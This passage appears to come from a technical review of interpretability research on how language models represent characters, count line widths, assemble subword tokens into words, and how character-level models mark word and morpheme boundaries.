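The calculation starts with the embeddings, which contain information about each token's length in characters. In the first layer, several attention heads estimate the number of characters in the line so far. Each head attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over the tokens after the break. Its output amounts to the number of tokens times four, roughly the average token length, corrected if the tokens are unusually long or short. Five heads together predict the character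 count with an R² of 0.93 (1 is perfect), and adding the second layer's heads raises this to 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the count as a position on a curve. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens at that point in a line. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A straight line would force the model either to crowd neighbouring counts together or to use very long vectors, and a separate direction for each count would take up 150 dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts similar and distant ones distinguishable in far fewer dimensions. As a side effect, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing, some counts that are far apart end up slightly similar again.

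The researchers first noticed the curve through a dictionary of features that works much like a sparse autoencoder. Ten of its features respond to the character count, each over a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strength indicates the position on the curve.

The model represents the line width on a separate curve, stored at the line breaks. Certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that a given character count lines up with a slightly greater width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the combined outputs of several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate of how many remain.

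Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a plane can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a plane to averaged states and tested it on real text. Given one position with a line break and one without, the plane would rank them correctly 91% of the time.

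Interventions support this account. In one prompt, the line had reached 42 of its 50 characters, and the next word, "aluminum" with a full stop, needed ten. The model predicted a line break. Replacing the count within the six dimensions was enough to change this prediction. Deleting those dimensions worsened the model's predictions mainly where a line break came next.

Gurnee and colleagues used the mechanism to predict an error. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in lists of changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted it into ordinary prose, the heads attended to it as well as to the line break, which disrupted the model's prediction. Of the 180 two-character strings they compared, most had a moderate effect, but a few, mainly ones used in code, strongly reduced the probability of a line break.

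This comes close to a recovered mechanism, the most demanding of the four meanings of "interpretable", and it concerns characters, which the model never receives as input. But Gurnee and colleagues still do not know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens. The work was also laborious. They made little progress with probes and interventions alone because they did not know which quantities to look for. Even the features were confusing until they tested them on specially constructed text. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, found similar features but reports that automatically generated labels often fail to describe their role in counting.

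A character model would make the counting easier, because every unit is one character long and the count is just the number of positions since the last line break. The model would still have to represent that number, compare it with the line width and allow for the next word. Allowing for the next word might even be harder, because a character model has to predict the length of a word it has not begun to spell, whereas a subword model often writes the whole word as one token.

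### Training a subword model to hold letters

Researchers can train a network to keep letters in a known place instead of searching for them after training. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, using T5-small, a Google model that reads and writes subword tokens. They tried it partly because Itzhak and Levy had found that RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, could spell only somewhat more than a third of the words tested.

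The method starts from a simple program for the task. To reverse a string of three letters, the program stores the letters in the variables V₁, V₂ and V₃ and outputs them in the opposite order. Huang and colleagues assigned each variable a fixed place in T5-small's 512-number hidden state. They reserved 256 of the numbers for letters, in 16 slots of 16, and left the rest for other information.

Suppose the network is processing the string *abc*, for which the correct output is *cba*. The researchers also run it on *def*, copy the 16 numbers in the slot for *d*, and paste them over the slot for *c*. If the slots hold letters, the network should now output *dba*, as if it had read *abd*. At first it won't, so the researchers train it on these swaps, along with ordinary examples of the task, until it does. "Type-level" means that a letter can move from any slot to any other, which pushes the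 network to represent *d* the same way wherever it occurs.

Huang and colleagues compared the result with ordinary T5-small, with a version that reads letters but writes tokens, and with ByT5-small, which reads and writes bytes. The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers on five tests.

| Test | T5, tokens | T5, tokens, with the new training | T5, letters in, tokens out | ByT5 |
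|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing strings, familiar tokens | 49.3 | 59.7 | 53.4 | 99.2 |
| Reversing strings, new tokens | 0.3 | 28.0 | 17.9 | 99.1 |
| Unscrambling words, new tokens | 2.9 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| Correcting spelling that depends on context | 36.6 | 46.6 | 45.3 | 33.7 |
| Hidden-word puzzles, hardest version | 64.1 | 64.8 | 51.1 | 57.5 |

ByT5 is far better at tasks that only involve manipulating letters. The subword model with the new training is best when the answer also depends on meaning and context, as in deciding whether "actuall" should be *actual* or *actually*. But it barely beats the ordinary subword model on the hidden-word puzzles.

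The network has no learned spelling for a token it did not see during training, so the researchers filled its slots with the average vector for each of the token's letters. The gain on new tokens therefore shows that the network can use letters supplied in this form, but not that it had already learned them. Another variant suggests that T5 learned spellings one token at a time. When it took tokens as input and produced letters as output, it reversed 99.2% of strings with familiar tokens even without the new training, but only 5.7% of strings with new ones.

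The training also made part of the network readable. When Huang and colleagues plotted the contents of the slots in two dimensions, instances of the same letter from different tokens clustered together, and vowels tended to lie near each other. The same positions in the ordinary subword model showed no such pattern.

In this model, a researcher can find what the network has stored as the third letter of a token, replace that letter, and predict the correct output. In that limited sense, the subword model's spelling is interpretable. But the network follows the program imperfectly. It scores 59.7% on familiar strings, so it often fails even when every letter has a slot, probably in part because it has to write the reversed string in tokens. Huang and colleagues also had to write a program for each task and train the network to follow it, so the method can't explain how an existing model such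 as Claude 3.5 Haiku handles spelling, and nobody has shown that it works at that size.

A character model provides the letters without this effort, which is an advantage for questions about the input, but its later layers may not keep the letters in separate slots. Huang and colleagues' plots compare the trained subword model only with an ordinary one, so they do not show whether the hidden states of ByT5, which reverses strings almost perfectly, are easier to read.

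## How subword models assemble words from pieces

The case for readable units depends mostly on premise 2, which holds that a model keeps working with its input units throughout its computation. Subword models allow a direct test, because they receive many words in several pieces. Researchers have found that early layers combine the pieces of a word into one representation, a process they call detokenization. The premise predicts instead that each piece would keep its own representation from the first layer to the last, so that a researcher could follow *un* and *happiness* separately. Detokenization usually happens at the last piece, because each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If a tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into *un*, *h* and *appiness*, the position of *appiness* is the first with access to all three.

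### The inner lexicon

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, proposed that language models have an inner lexicon, a store of words that extends beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. They first tested whether Meta's 32-layer Llama 2 7B represents words differently from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical endings such as *ing* at the end. They then used a simple classifier to tell words from nonwords by the model's hidden states at the last token. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and reached 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last token it reached only 61%, so the difference depends on the model having read the complete word. The classifier's errors included labeling the rare word *Unitarianism* as nonsense and the invented *nonwith* as a word.

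They then tried to read the whole word from the hidden state. They took words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and fed them to the model in pieces, such as *cats* as *ca* and *ts*. To identify the word the model had just read rather than the token it might write next, they used a version of the logit lens based on the input embeddings. At layer 15, the embedding closest to the hidden state at the last piece was that of the whole word in more than 80% of cases. This was true in at least one layer for 93% of the words. When the words contained a typo, as in *develpoment*, the closest embedding at the best layer was still that of the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases.

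Words that always take several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues prompted the model to repeat a word twice, but replaced the word with a single vector, the hidden state of the original word's last token. With vectors from the best layers, the model wrote out the original word in 64% of cases. For 23% of the words, no layer's vector produced the original word. The inner lexicon may lack these words, or the prompt may fail to elicit them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a newer method that assigns a single direction to a concept whose name takes several tokens, then uses that direction for interventions.

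Kaplan and colleagues describe detokenization as two steps. Attention first collects information from the word's earlier pieces, and the feed-forward step then adds a vector that represents the whole word. In layers 1 and 2 (counting from zero), the last piece of a two-token word attends more to the token before it than a single-token word does. From layer 3 to layer 17, it attends less.

To test the second step, they split words such as *eating* into *eat* and *ing* and looked for feed-forward outputs that themselves decoded as *eating*. These occurred in about 5% of layers. When they set these outputs to zero, the share of words that could be read from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random feed-forward outputs had little effect. The model's answers also depended on these outputs. Llama 2 named the capital of a country correctly 88% of the time when the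 country's name came in two pieces. Accuracy fell to 74% when they removed random outputs and to 41% when they removed the outputs that decoded as the country's name.

Information about the separate pieces also seems to fade. *From Tokens to Words* cites *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) for evidence that, in early layers, the last token of a word or name loses information about the tokens before it. A researcher who looks for *un* in the middle layers may therefore find little of it left at the word's last token. The same erasure can mark units longer than a word. *Token Erasure* lists both the word *reticulum* and the phrase *all that apply* as candidate vocabulary items.

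### A weak signal and a feed-forward block

Part of this process can be seen in a model's weights, without running the model. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) broke GPT-2's first-layer attention into separate terms and found that it favors nearby tokens and contributes to detokenization.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used interventions to find which components combine a word's pieces. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they fed single-token words to Llama 2 7B in pieces. They scored each split by its "canonicity", the cosine similarity, after the second-to-last layer, between the hidden state at the last piece and the hidden state when the model receives the word as one token. A score near 1 means that the split made almost no difference. For the 20% of splits with the highest canonicity, the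 model's most likely next token was the same as for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest 20%.

They then built pairs of splits that have one piece in common, where one split works and the other fails:

- *po* + *or* (canonicity 0.91) and *err* + *or* (0.48) have the same last piece. Any difference at that position must come from the first piece, through attention.
- *fo* + *lder* (0.94) and *fo* + *od* (0.51) have the same first piece. Attention has almost the same information to pass on in both cases, so the difference must come mainly from how the model processes the last piece.

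For the first kind of pair, they ran the model on *po* + *or*, saved the output of one component at the position of *or*, and inserted it into a run on *err* + *or*. If that component carries the relevant information, the final state should move towards the one for *poor*. Average similarity to the final state for the unsplit source word was about 0.43 without the swap, compared with about 0.95 for the successful split. Swapping the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of this gap, more than any other single component. It also raised the share of cases where the model's most likely next token matched the one for the unsplit source word from 3.5% to 27.6%. Inserting the output from an unrelated word gave 3.9%.

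Attention also carries information between separate words, so the effect might not have come from word assembly. Busigin and Pinter tested this with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". For these pairs, the same swap closed only 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on a similar measure.

The second kind of pair gave the opposite result. Swapping the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and swapping the feed-forward output of layer 1 closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the first piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last piece. The attention output is still far from a representation of the whole word. Three heads carry most of the signal, and their outputs have an average cosine of only 0.053 with the whole word's embedding.

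Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about the feed-forward step. When they scaled the output of the layer 1 block from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They take this as evidence that the block computes the word's representation gradually instead of looking up a stored entry. But adding a looked-up vector at half strength would also change the hidden state only partway, so the test does not clearly rule out a lookup.

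Longer words take a few more layers to assemble. The state at the last piece contains most of what the model needs by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. In longer words, the middle pieces pass along information about the first piece. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the states of all the middle pieces with those from a failed split, canonicity fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words.

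The same two steps appeared in all twelve models they tested, which came from eight families and had between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. Detokenization was concentrated in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. How many layers it took depended on how the model represents position:

| Position method | Models | Layer by which a two-piece word is mostly assembled |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary (attention depends on the distance between tokens) | 6 | 1 to 3 |
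| ALiBi (attention weakens with distance) | 1 | 5 |
| Learned (each position has its own vector) | 5 | 5 to 10 |

Size, tokenizer and training text did not separate the groups. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a rotary model can direct a head to the preceding token, whereas a model with learned positions must first identify that token. They have not tested this explanation.

These results describe a mechanism in some detail, and interventions support it. But the method compares each split word with its single-token version, so it covers only words that the researchers split artificially. It leaves out technical terms and names that always take several tokens, for which detokenization probably matters most. Kaplan and colleagues studied such words, but not at the level of individual components.

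### Splits that mislead the model

Detokenization sometimes fails, and the failures do not follow what a human reader would expect. Busigin and Pinter give examples in which the same word works in one split and fails in another:

| Word | Successful split | Failed split | Continuations predicted after the failed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| advanced | ad + vanced | advance + d | raft, iet |
| shown | sh + own | show + n | ights, roll |
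| median | med + ian | media + n | ation, in |

When *d* follows *advance*, the model seems to treat the *d* as the start of a new word, such as *draft* or *diet*. When *n* follows *media*, its most likely continuation completes the *n* as *nation*.

A linguist would prefer the failed splits of *advanced* and *shown*, since they separate the verb from its ending. An attribution score for *-d* or *-n* would look informative, but here the model has not used the letter as an ending. Busigin and Pinter chose these examples for their large differences, so the examples don't show that morpheme boundaries are generally bad places to split words. Kaplan and colleagues could read most words from Llama 2 after splitting them at suffixes such as *-ing*. A single final letter is probably harder because it can also begin many other words. A model trained on morpheme tokens would have had many examples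 of *-d* as an ending in its training data and might handle it well.

Busigin and Pinter also found that the early layers already indicate whether a split will succeed. They took the splits in the highest and lowest fifths for canonicity and averaged each group's hidden states at the layer where assembly is mostly complete. The difference between the averages gives one direction:

d = (μ_success − μ_failure) / ‖μ_success − μ_failure‖

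Projecting a new word's hidden state onto d gives a score that predicts the outcome. AUROC measures the quality of these predictions as the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 2, AUROC was 0.94 on words without context and 0.97 with a direction fitted to words inside Wikipedia sentences. Across the twelve models, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 without context and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences. These figures leave out the middle 60% of splits, which are presumably the hardest to classify. Even so, software could use such a direction to flag a misread word before the model writes its answer.

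### Text in unfamiliar tokens

If models build their own word representations, they should cope with token sequences that their tokenizer would never produce. *Broken Tokens?* tested this on 20 benchmarks by re-splitting the prompts, either at random or into single characters, without training the models further. The table shows the average share of their normal performance that the models kept.

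| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages overstate the weaker results, because a model can score points on multiple-choice questions by guessing. On one set of science questions, mostly with four options, OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text was split into single characters.

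Splitting text into single characters helped with some tasks. Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. Spelling words out also helped in Liao and Shi's rhyme test.

All three models had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. Models without this training wrote nonsense such as "Yoou" and "haviin" after a prompt in single characters, but they had more trouble writing than reading. When asked to repeat a word given in unusual tokens, Llama 3.1 succeeded more than 90% of the time both with and without instruction tuning. Both versions were close to chance at telling an unusual tokenization from a real misspelling. *Broken Tokens?* suggests that the untuned model treats the prompt as badly spelled and continues in the same style, while the tuned model has learned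 to answer fluently however the request is written. Another result supports this explanation: a small model learned to write fluent answers only when its training examples clearly separated the request from the response.

This robustness is weaker outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested models in 27 languages on six tasks. Random splits lowered performance by an average of 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B, relative to their normal scores. Splitting text into single characters lowered it by 41%, 16% and 21%, respectively. Performance fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer normally cuts into more pieces. Most of the loss remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only alternative splits of about the normal length, so the longer input is not the main reason for it.

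The study left out languages such as Tamil and Bengali because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. The results don't cover the languages where subword models have the most assembling to do. They do show that a model can depend heavily on its usual tokens even if it builds words internally. Most detailed studies of detokenization use English, where that dependence seems weakest.

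### Feeding letters to a subword model

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* tested whether models given single characters work on the letters throughout or rebuild words from them. It tested three instruction-tuned models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using a method similar to Kaplan and colleagues'.

At each layer ℓ, the study compares the hidden state h of every letter with the input embeddings of the whole vocabulary,

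p = softmax(W_embed h),

and keeps the five tokens with the highest probability. Let T be the set of tokens that the tokenizer would normally have produced for the text, and P(ℓ) the set of all tokens kept at any position in layer ℓ. The recovery score is the share of the normal tokens that appear among those kept:

R(ℓ) = |T ∩ P(ℓ)| / |T|

If the text is "natural gas" and *gas* appears among the top five tokens at some letter but *natural* never does, the score is 1/2. The table gives the range across the four sets of questions, using each model's best layer for recovery.

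| Model | Normal accuracy | Loss with single characters (percentage points) | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81–97% | 3.5–7.8 | 96–97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85–96% | 2.3–9.1 | 51–55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74–89% | 30.8–35.8 | 56–71% |

The explanation fits Gemma well, since Gemma recovers nearly every token and loses little accuracy. It fits Qwen and Llama less well. Qwen recovers only about half the tokens but also loses little accuracy, while Llama recovers more than Qwen but loses over 30 points.

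Timing explains part of this. Llama recovers only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later, perhaps too late to use them. Within a model family, larger models recovered more tokens early and were more robust. On the easier science questions, for example, the loss was 24.5 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 6.7 for 3B and 2.3 for 7B.

But timing does not explain why Qwen2.5 7B does so well. Mistral 7B has a similar recovery curve, yet it lost 58.4 points on the same questions. Qwen also recovered 86% of two-letter tokens but only 39% of those with five or more letters. These longer tokens must include many of the words that matter most in a question. *Word Recovery* tested some differences in architecture and found none that explained the gap between model families.

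The score may miss words that a model represents in a different form, since it counts a word only if the hidden state resembles the word's input embedding. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) found in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* that models differ in how they combine pieces. They processed the two pieces of English words separately, added the resulting vectors, and looked for one rotation that would map all the sums onto the vectors for the whole words. This worked well for Gemma 2 even in late layers. For Qwen2.5 it worked mainly in earlier layers, and for Llama 3 it worked only moderately at the embeddings and hardly at all after them. If Gemma's hidden states stay closer to its embeddings, it could score higher than Qwen without recovering words any better. Peng and colleagues did not test this, and they used normal subword pieces instead of letters.

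The recovery score can also be too high because it counts a token that appears anywhere in the text. For example, *gas* would count even if it appeared only at a letter of *natural*. A passage of 100 letters gives up to 500 chances for a match. *Word Recovery* therefore repeated the analysis and counted a token only if it appeared at one of its own letters. The scores were slightly lower, but the order of the models and the pattern across layers stayed the same.

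To test whether the models use the recovered words, the study removed the direction of each word from the hidden states at its letters, starting at a chosen layer and continuing to the last:

h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩w

Here w is the word's vector in the output matrix. If w has length one, the formula removes exactly the part of h that points in the direction of w. Accuracy dropped sharply when the removal began in early layers and hardly at all when it began in late layers. In Llama, removing the few words recovered early did far more damage than removing the many recovered later.

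This suggests that the models need the recovered words, but the test has two weaknesses. First, a removal that starts early affects more layers than one that starts late, and the paper reports no comparison with removing random directions. Second, the study detects words with the input embeddings but removes them with the output matrix. These are separate tables in Qwen2.5 7B, so the removed direction may differ from the one used to detect the word.

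A second intervention, which does not depend on either table, blocked attention between letters of the same word while leaving attention between words intact. Blocking within-word attention from the early layers onwards lowered accuracy substantially, but blocking it only in later layers had much less effect. Blocking it in the first five layers alone lowered recovery scores in all three models.

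In one example, the model received "What is the capital of France?" as single characters and gave *Paris* a probability of 99.98%. With attention blocked only among the letters of *France*, that probability fell to 18%, and the next most likely answers were *Rome* at 17% and *Berlin* at 12%. The model still favored capital cities, but it had mostly lost the information about which country the question named. If the model had worked on individual letters throughout, it could still have gathered them from their separate positions when it chose its answer.

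When given letters, these models rebuilt words in the early layers, and their later computation depended on those words rather than directly on the letters. Researchers studying a model with letter input therefore also have to explain how it assembles letters into words.

These results don't establish what a model trained on characters does. Gemma, Qwen and Llama can reuse what they have already learned by turning letters back into subword tokens, but a model trained on characters has no subword vocabulary. Wang and colleagues' experiment with averaging neighbouring bytes suggests that such a model might still form larger units of its own.

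## What has been found inside models trained on characters and bytes

Models trained on characters from the start should be the most likely to keep working with letters from the first layer to the last, as premise 2 requires.

### Neurons that mark the ends of words

The first character models that researchers examined closely were mostly LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They read text one character at a time and update a hidden state after each one. Researchers call each number in that state a neuron. A small LSTM has only a few hundred neurons, so researchers can record all their values over a long text and look for patterns by eye.

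Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, examined individual neurons in an English model with a single layer of 256. They trained the model on text from a seven-million-character sample of Wikipedia, then fed the training text back in and listed the five places where each neuron responded most strongly. About 40 neurons had a pattern a person could name. One responded to closing punctuation, and another peaked after strings such as *concentra* and *accommoda*, where an ending like *-tion* is likely to follow.

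A third neuron peaked at the ends of words. Its activation had a correlation of only 0.08 with the probability the model gave to a space, so it was not simply predicting the next space. It also peaked inside longer words, for instance after *it* in *its* and after *according* in *accordingly*. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez think it marks the end of a familiar string, whether or not the word ends there.

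They then trained a probe to find morpheme boundaries from the model's hidden states, using 2,275 English words with reference segmentations. The scores are F1, in percent.

| Boundary | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| End of a whole word | | 90.9 |
| Inside a word, after a string that could itself end a word | *drink + ing* | 68.9 |
| Inside a word, after a string that could not | *dis + like*, *intens + ify* | 27.6 |
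| All boundaries inside words | | 53.3 |

The model seems to find morphemes mainly by recognising words. This works for *drink + ing*, but it also led the probe to cut *antenna* into *ant* and *enna*. Context helps to some extent. In "the Himalayan regions of intensely", the probe put no boundary after the *in* of *intensely*, perhaps because the preposition *in* could not follow *of* there. English suits this strategy because many of its stems are also words. In a language where stems rarely stand alone, a character model might find far fewer morphemes.

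The text the model generated also suggests that it had learned some morphemes. About one word in twenty was not an English word, and some of these, such as *breaked* and *indicatement*, combine a real verb with a real suffix. The model had probably learned the suffixes as reusable pieces, since it is unlikely to have copied these words from Wikipedia.

These neurons help people interpret the model, but only to a limited extent. Roughly 216 neurons had no pattern that a person could name. Five examples are also weak evidence for the patterns in the others, since the sparse-autoencoder feature for "starts with S" looked reliable until researchers checked the word *short*. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez did not switch the word neuron off, so their experiments don't show whether the model's predictions depend on it.

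### Text without spaces

In *Tabula nearly rasa*, Hahn and Baroni (2019) trained character models on the English, German and Italian Wikipedias, using between 463 million and 2.3 billion words per language. They kept punctuation but removed all spaces, which would have given the models an easy way to learn where words end. To look for neurons that track word boundaries, they took 10,000 positions in the text, half of them at the end of a word, and computed how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with whether the position was at a word end.

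Only a few neurons stood out in each language. The best had correlations of 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian. An early version of the analysis missed them because it counted only correlations above 0.70. Whether a model counts as having a boundary neuron therefore depends partly on the cut-off researchers choose.

Hahn and Baroni then tested how well the best single neuron could identify word ends, using one threshold on its activation, and compared it with a probe that used the whole hidden layer. Half the test positions were word ends, so guessing would score 50%. The test words did not appear in the probe's training data.

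| Language | Best single neuron | Whole hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| German | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Italian | 75.5% | 82.9% |

A probe using only the German neuron slightly outperformed a probe using the whole layer that contains it. The larger probe had about a thousand inputs and only 1,000 training examples, so it probably fitted some chance patterns in them.

One neuron therefore carries much of the information about boundaries, but its peaks do not always match the boundaries of written words. It peaked after *haupt*, *auf* and *gabe*, the parts of the German *Hauptaufgabe* ("main task"), and after *but* in the English surname *Buttrich*. Its activation stayed low inside the three-word Italian phrase *in seguito a* ("following"), which has one fixed meaning.

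The German errors follow the same pattern. Hahn and Baroni listed the 30 strings that the neuron most often split off from longer words by mistake. Twenty were prefixes, suffixes or parts of compounds, such as *haupt* in *Hauptstadt* ("capital"). Another four were common function words that occur inside other words, such as *sie* ("she") in *sieben* ("seven"). Of the 30 boundaries the neuron missed most often, 24 fell inside frequent combinations such as *bis heute* ("to date").

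So these models form units larger than a letter even when nothing in the text marks them, which counts against premise 2. These units are also less tidy than the ones people would choose, since the same neuron responds to morphemes, words, set phrases and chance resemblances. When the neuron's response peaks, a researcher would still have to check which of these caused it.

### Is grammar easier to decode from characters or from words?

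Hahn and Baroni also trained models on whole words, which allows a comparison. In one experiment, they trained a probe to tell singular from plural in German nouns whose plurals end in *-n*, *-s* or *-e*. They then tested it on nouns whose plural changes only a vowel, such as *Apfel* and *Äpfel* ("apple" and "apples"), so it could not rely on the endings it was trained on.

The probe scored 60.8% on the character model's hidden states, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 97.5% on the word model's vectors for words in that model's vocabulary. About half of the nouns were missing from the vocabulary. Hahn and Baroni had the word model guess on those, and it still scored 74.2% overall. The character model had learned something general about plurals, but much of what it learned was tied to particular endings.

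Vocabulary gaps hurt the word model far more when the task was to tell German nouns from verbs. It scored 97.4% on words in its vocabulary, while the character model scored 89.0% on all words. But 92% of the test words were missing from the word model's vocabulary, and with guesses for those words included, its score was only 53.5%. Larger units can make a hidden state easier to decode if the model has a unit for the word.

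### Differences between languages

The internal organisation of character models also seems to depend on the language. In *Character Eyes*, Pinter, Marone and Eisenstein (2019) trained networks to label parts of speech in 24 languages. Each network used 64 neurons to read a word's characters forwards and 64 to read them backwards, then passed the result to further layers that handled the sentence.

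For each neuron, Pinter and colleagues averaged the size of its activation over a word's characters and sorted the words into 16 bins by this average. They then computed the mutual information between a word's bin b and its part of speech t:

I = Σₜ Σ_b P(t, b) · ln [ P(t, b) / (P(t) P(b)) ]

This measure is zero if a neuron's activity is unrelated to the part of speech, and it grows as verbs, nouns and other classes produce more distinct levels of activity. The paper adds up the values for all 128 neurons.

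| Language | Type | Total | Tagging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | agglutinative | 71.0 | 87.6% |
| Coptic | agglutinative | 58.1 | 92.5% |
| Hungarian | agglutinative | 47.9 | 92.0% |
| Turkish | agglutinative | 30.1 | 92.5% |
| Basque | agglutinative | 20.6 | 92.4% |
| English | fusional | 16.0 | 93.3% |
| Arabic | root and pattern | 12.6 | 95.9% |
| Hebrew | root and pattern | 11.4 | 94.6% |

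Most agglutinative languages rank high. Their suffixes keep the same form from word to word, so a single neuron can learn to respond to one. Single neurons reveal much less in Arabic and Hebrew, where the root is interleaved with a pattern of vowels. Irish is an exception, a fusional language that ranks second with 62.0. If this ranking is right, individual neurons in a character model are easiest to interpret in languages whose morphemes are easiest to separate.

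But the Arabic network tags words more accurately than the Tamil one, so it must hold the relevant information in a form the measure doesn't capture, probably in combinations of neurons. Estimates of mutual information also tend to be too high when they are based on few words, and the collections of annotated text differ greatly in size, so the amount of data may explain part of the ranking.

The direction in which neurons read a word also mattered. Pinter and colleagues ranked the neurons by how informative they were and examined the top group, which accounted for half the total. In this group, 71% read forwards in Coptic, which puts much of its grammar in prefixes, while 80% read backwards in English, which relies on suffixes. In both languages, then, most of these neurons read the affix first. Coptic was the only prefixing language available, so the study could not check whether the pattern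 holds more widely.

### Words, subwords, morphemes and characters in one experiment

In *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) trained separate recurrent translation networks on source text split into words, BPE tokens, Morfessor segments, or characters. They always split the target text with BPE. BPE split *shooting* into *sho* and *oting*, while Morfessor split it into *shoot* and *ing*.

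After training, they froze each network and trained a linear probe on its hidden states. For words split into several pieces, they used the state at the last piece, which worked better than averaging over all the pieces. One task was to predict a word's full grammatical description. For the German verb *empfängt* ("receives"), for example, the answer is a finite verb in the third person singular, present tense, indicative mood. There were 509 possible descriptions in German, 602 in Russian and 1,004 in Czech.

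| Source language | Most frequent description for each word | BPE | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 68.3% | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Czech | 70.4% | 78.6% | 88.3% |
| Russian | 74.8% | 80.0% | 88.8% |

Characters did best in every language pair, followed by Morfessor segments, BPE and words. The gap between characters and words reached 14 percentage points in the languages with the richest grammar but was only 1.2 points in English. It was widest for words that were rare or absent in the training text, where a character network can still use the word's ending.

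The ranking changed when the task concerned relations between words. Given the hidden states of *Obama* and *receives* in "Obama receives Netanyahu", for example, the probe had to identify *Obama* as the subject of *receives*. In a related task, it had to identify roles in the sentence's meaning, such as the place where something happens. Subwords did better than characters on these tasks, and Morfessor segments usually did best. Rico Sennrich had earlier compared the scores that translation models give to correct and slightly altered translations, and had also found subword models better at handling words that depend on each other over a distance.

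Belinkov and colleagues suspected that character networks need more depth because they start from smaller pieces, so they trained character networks with a third layer.

| Task | Characters, layer 2 | Characters, layer 3 | Best subword model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations, Czech | 89.3% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Grammatical relations, English | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| Roles in meaning, Czech | 84.3% | 85.2% | 86.3% |
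| Roles in meaning, English | 78.9% | 79.6% | 80.4% |

The third layer nearly closed the gap for grammatical relations and left a gap of about one point for semantic roles. This is consistent with a character network using some of its layers to assemble words before relating them to each other.

These results suggest that word form is easier to decode from the hidden states of character models, and that sentence structure is slightly easier to decode from those of morpheme models. This doesn't make either kind of model easier to understand, because a successful probe shows that information is present but not whether the network uses it.

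In Russian, the probe did almost nine points better on characters than on BPE, yet the character network translated slightly worse, with a BLEU score of 21.3 compared with 22.4. Either the network made little use of the extra grammatical information, or weaknesses elsewhere outweighed it, and the probe results don't show which. Belinkov and colleagues also probed untrained networks with random weights. Even there, the probe predicted grammatical relations better from the first layer than from the word embeddings alone. It did much worse on later layers, whereas in trained networks it did better on them.

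All of these networks were recurrent and had at most four layers. A transformer with dozens of layers and direct access to every earlier position could build larger units differently, or not build them at all.

### How a byte transformer copies a phrase

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of premise 2 in a modern model. They studied a byte transformer with one billion parameters, 28 layers and no built-in mechanism for grouping bytes. The model had to copy a short phrase, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily", from earlier in the prompt.

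Copying is useful here because the two possible strategies should produce different attention patterns. A model that works letter by letter should attend to *q* when it is about to write *q*, then to *u*, then to *i*, and so on through the phrase. A model that has combined each word into one vector should attend to the same place while writing all five letters of *quiet*.

Wang and colleagues measured how much each position in the copy attended to each position in the original, averaged over all attention heads and ten six-word phrases. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and several letters in a row attended to the same position. This happened even when the researchers removed the spaces, so that the input became "quietbirdscrossoceanwavesdaily", and when they replaced the spaces with vertical bars, semicolons or the word *and*.

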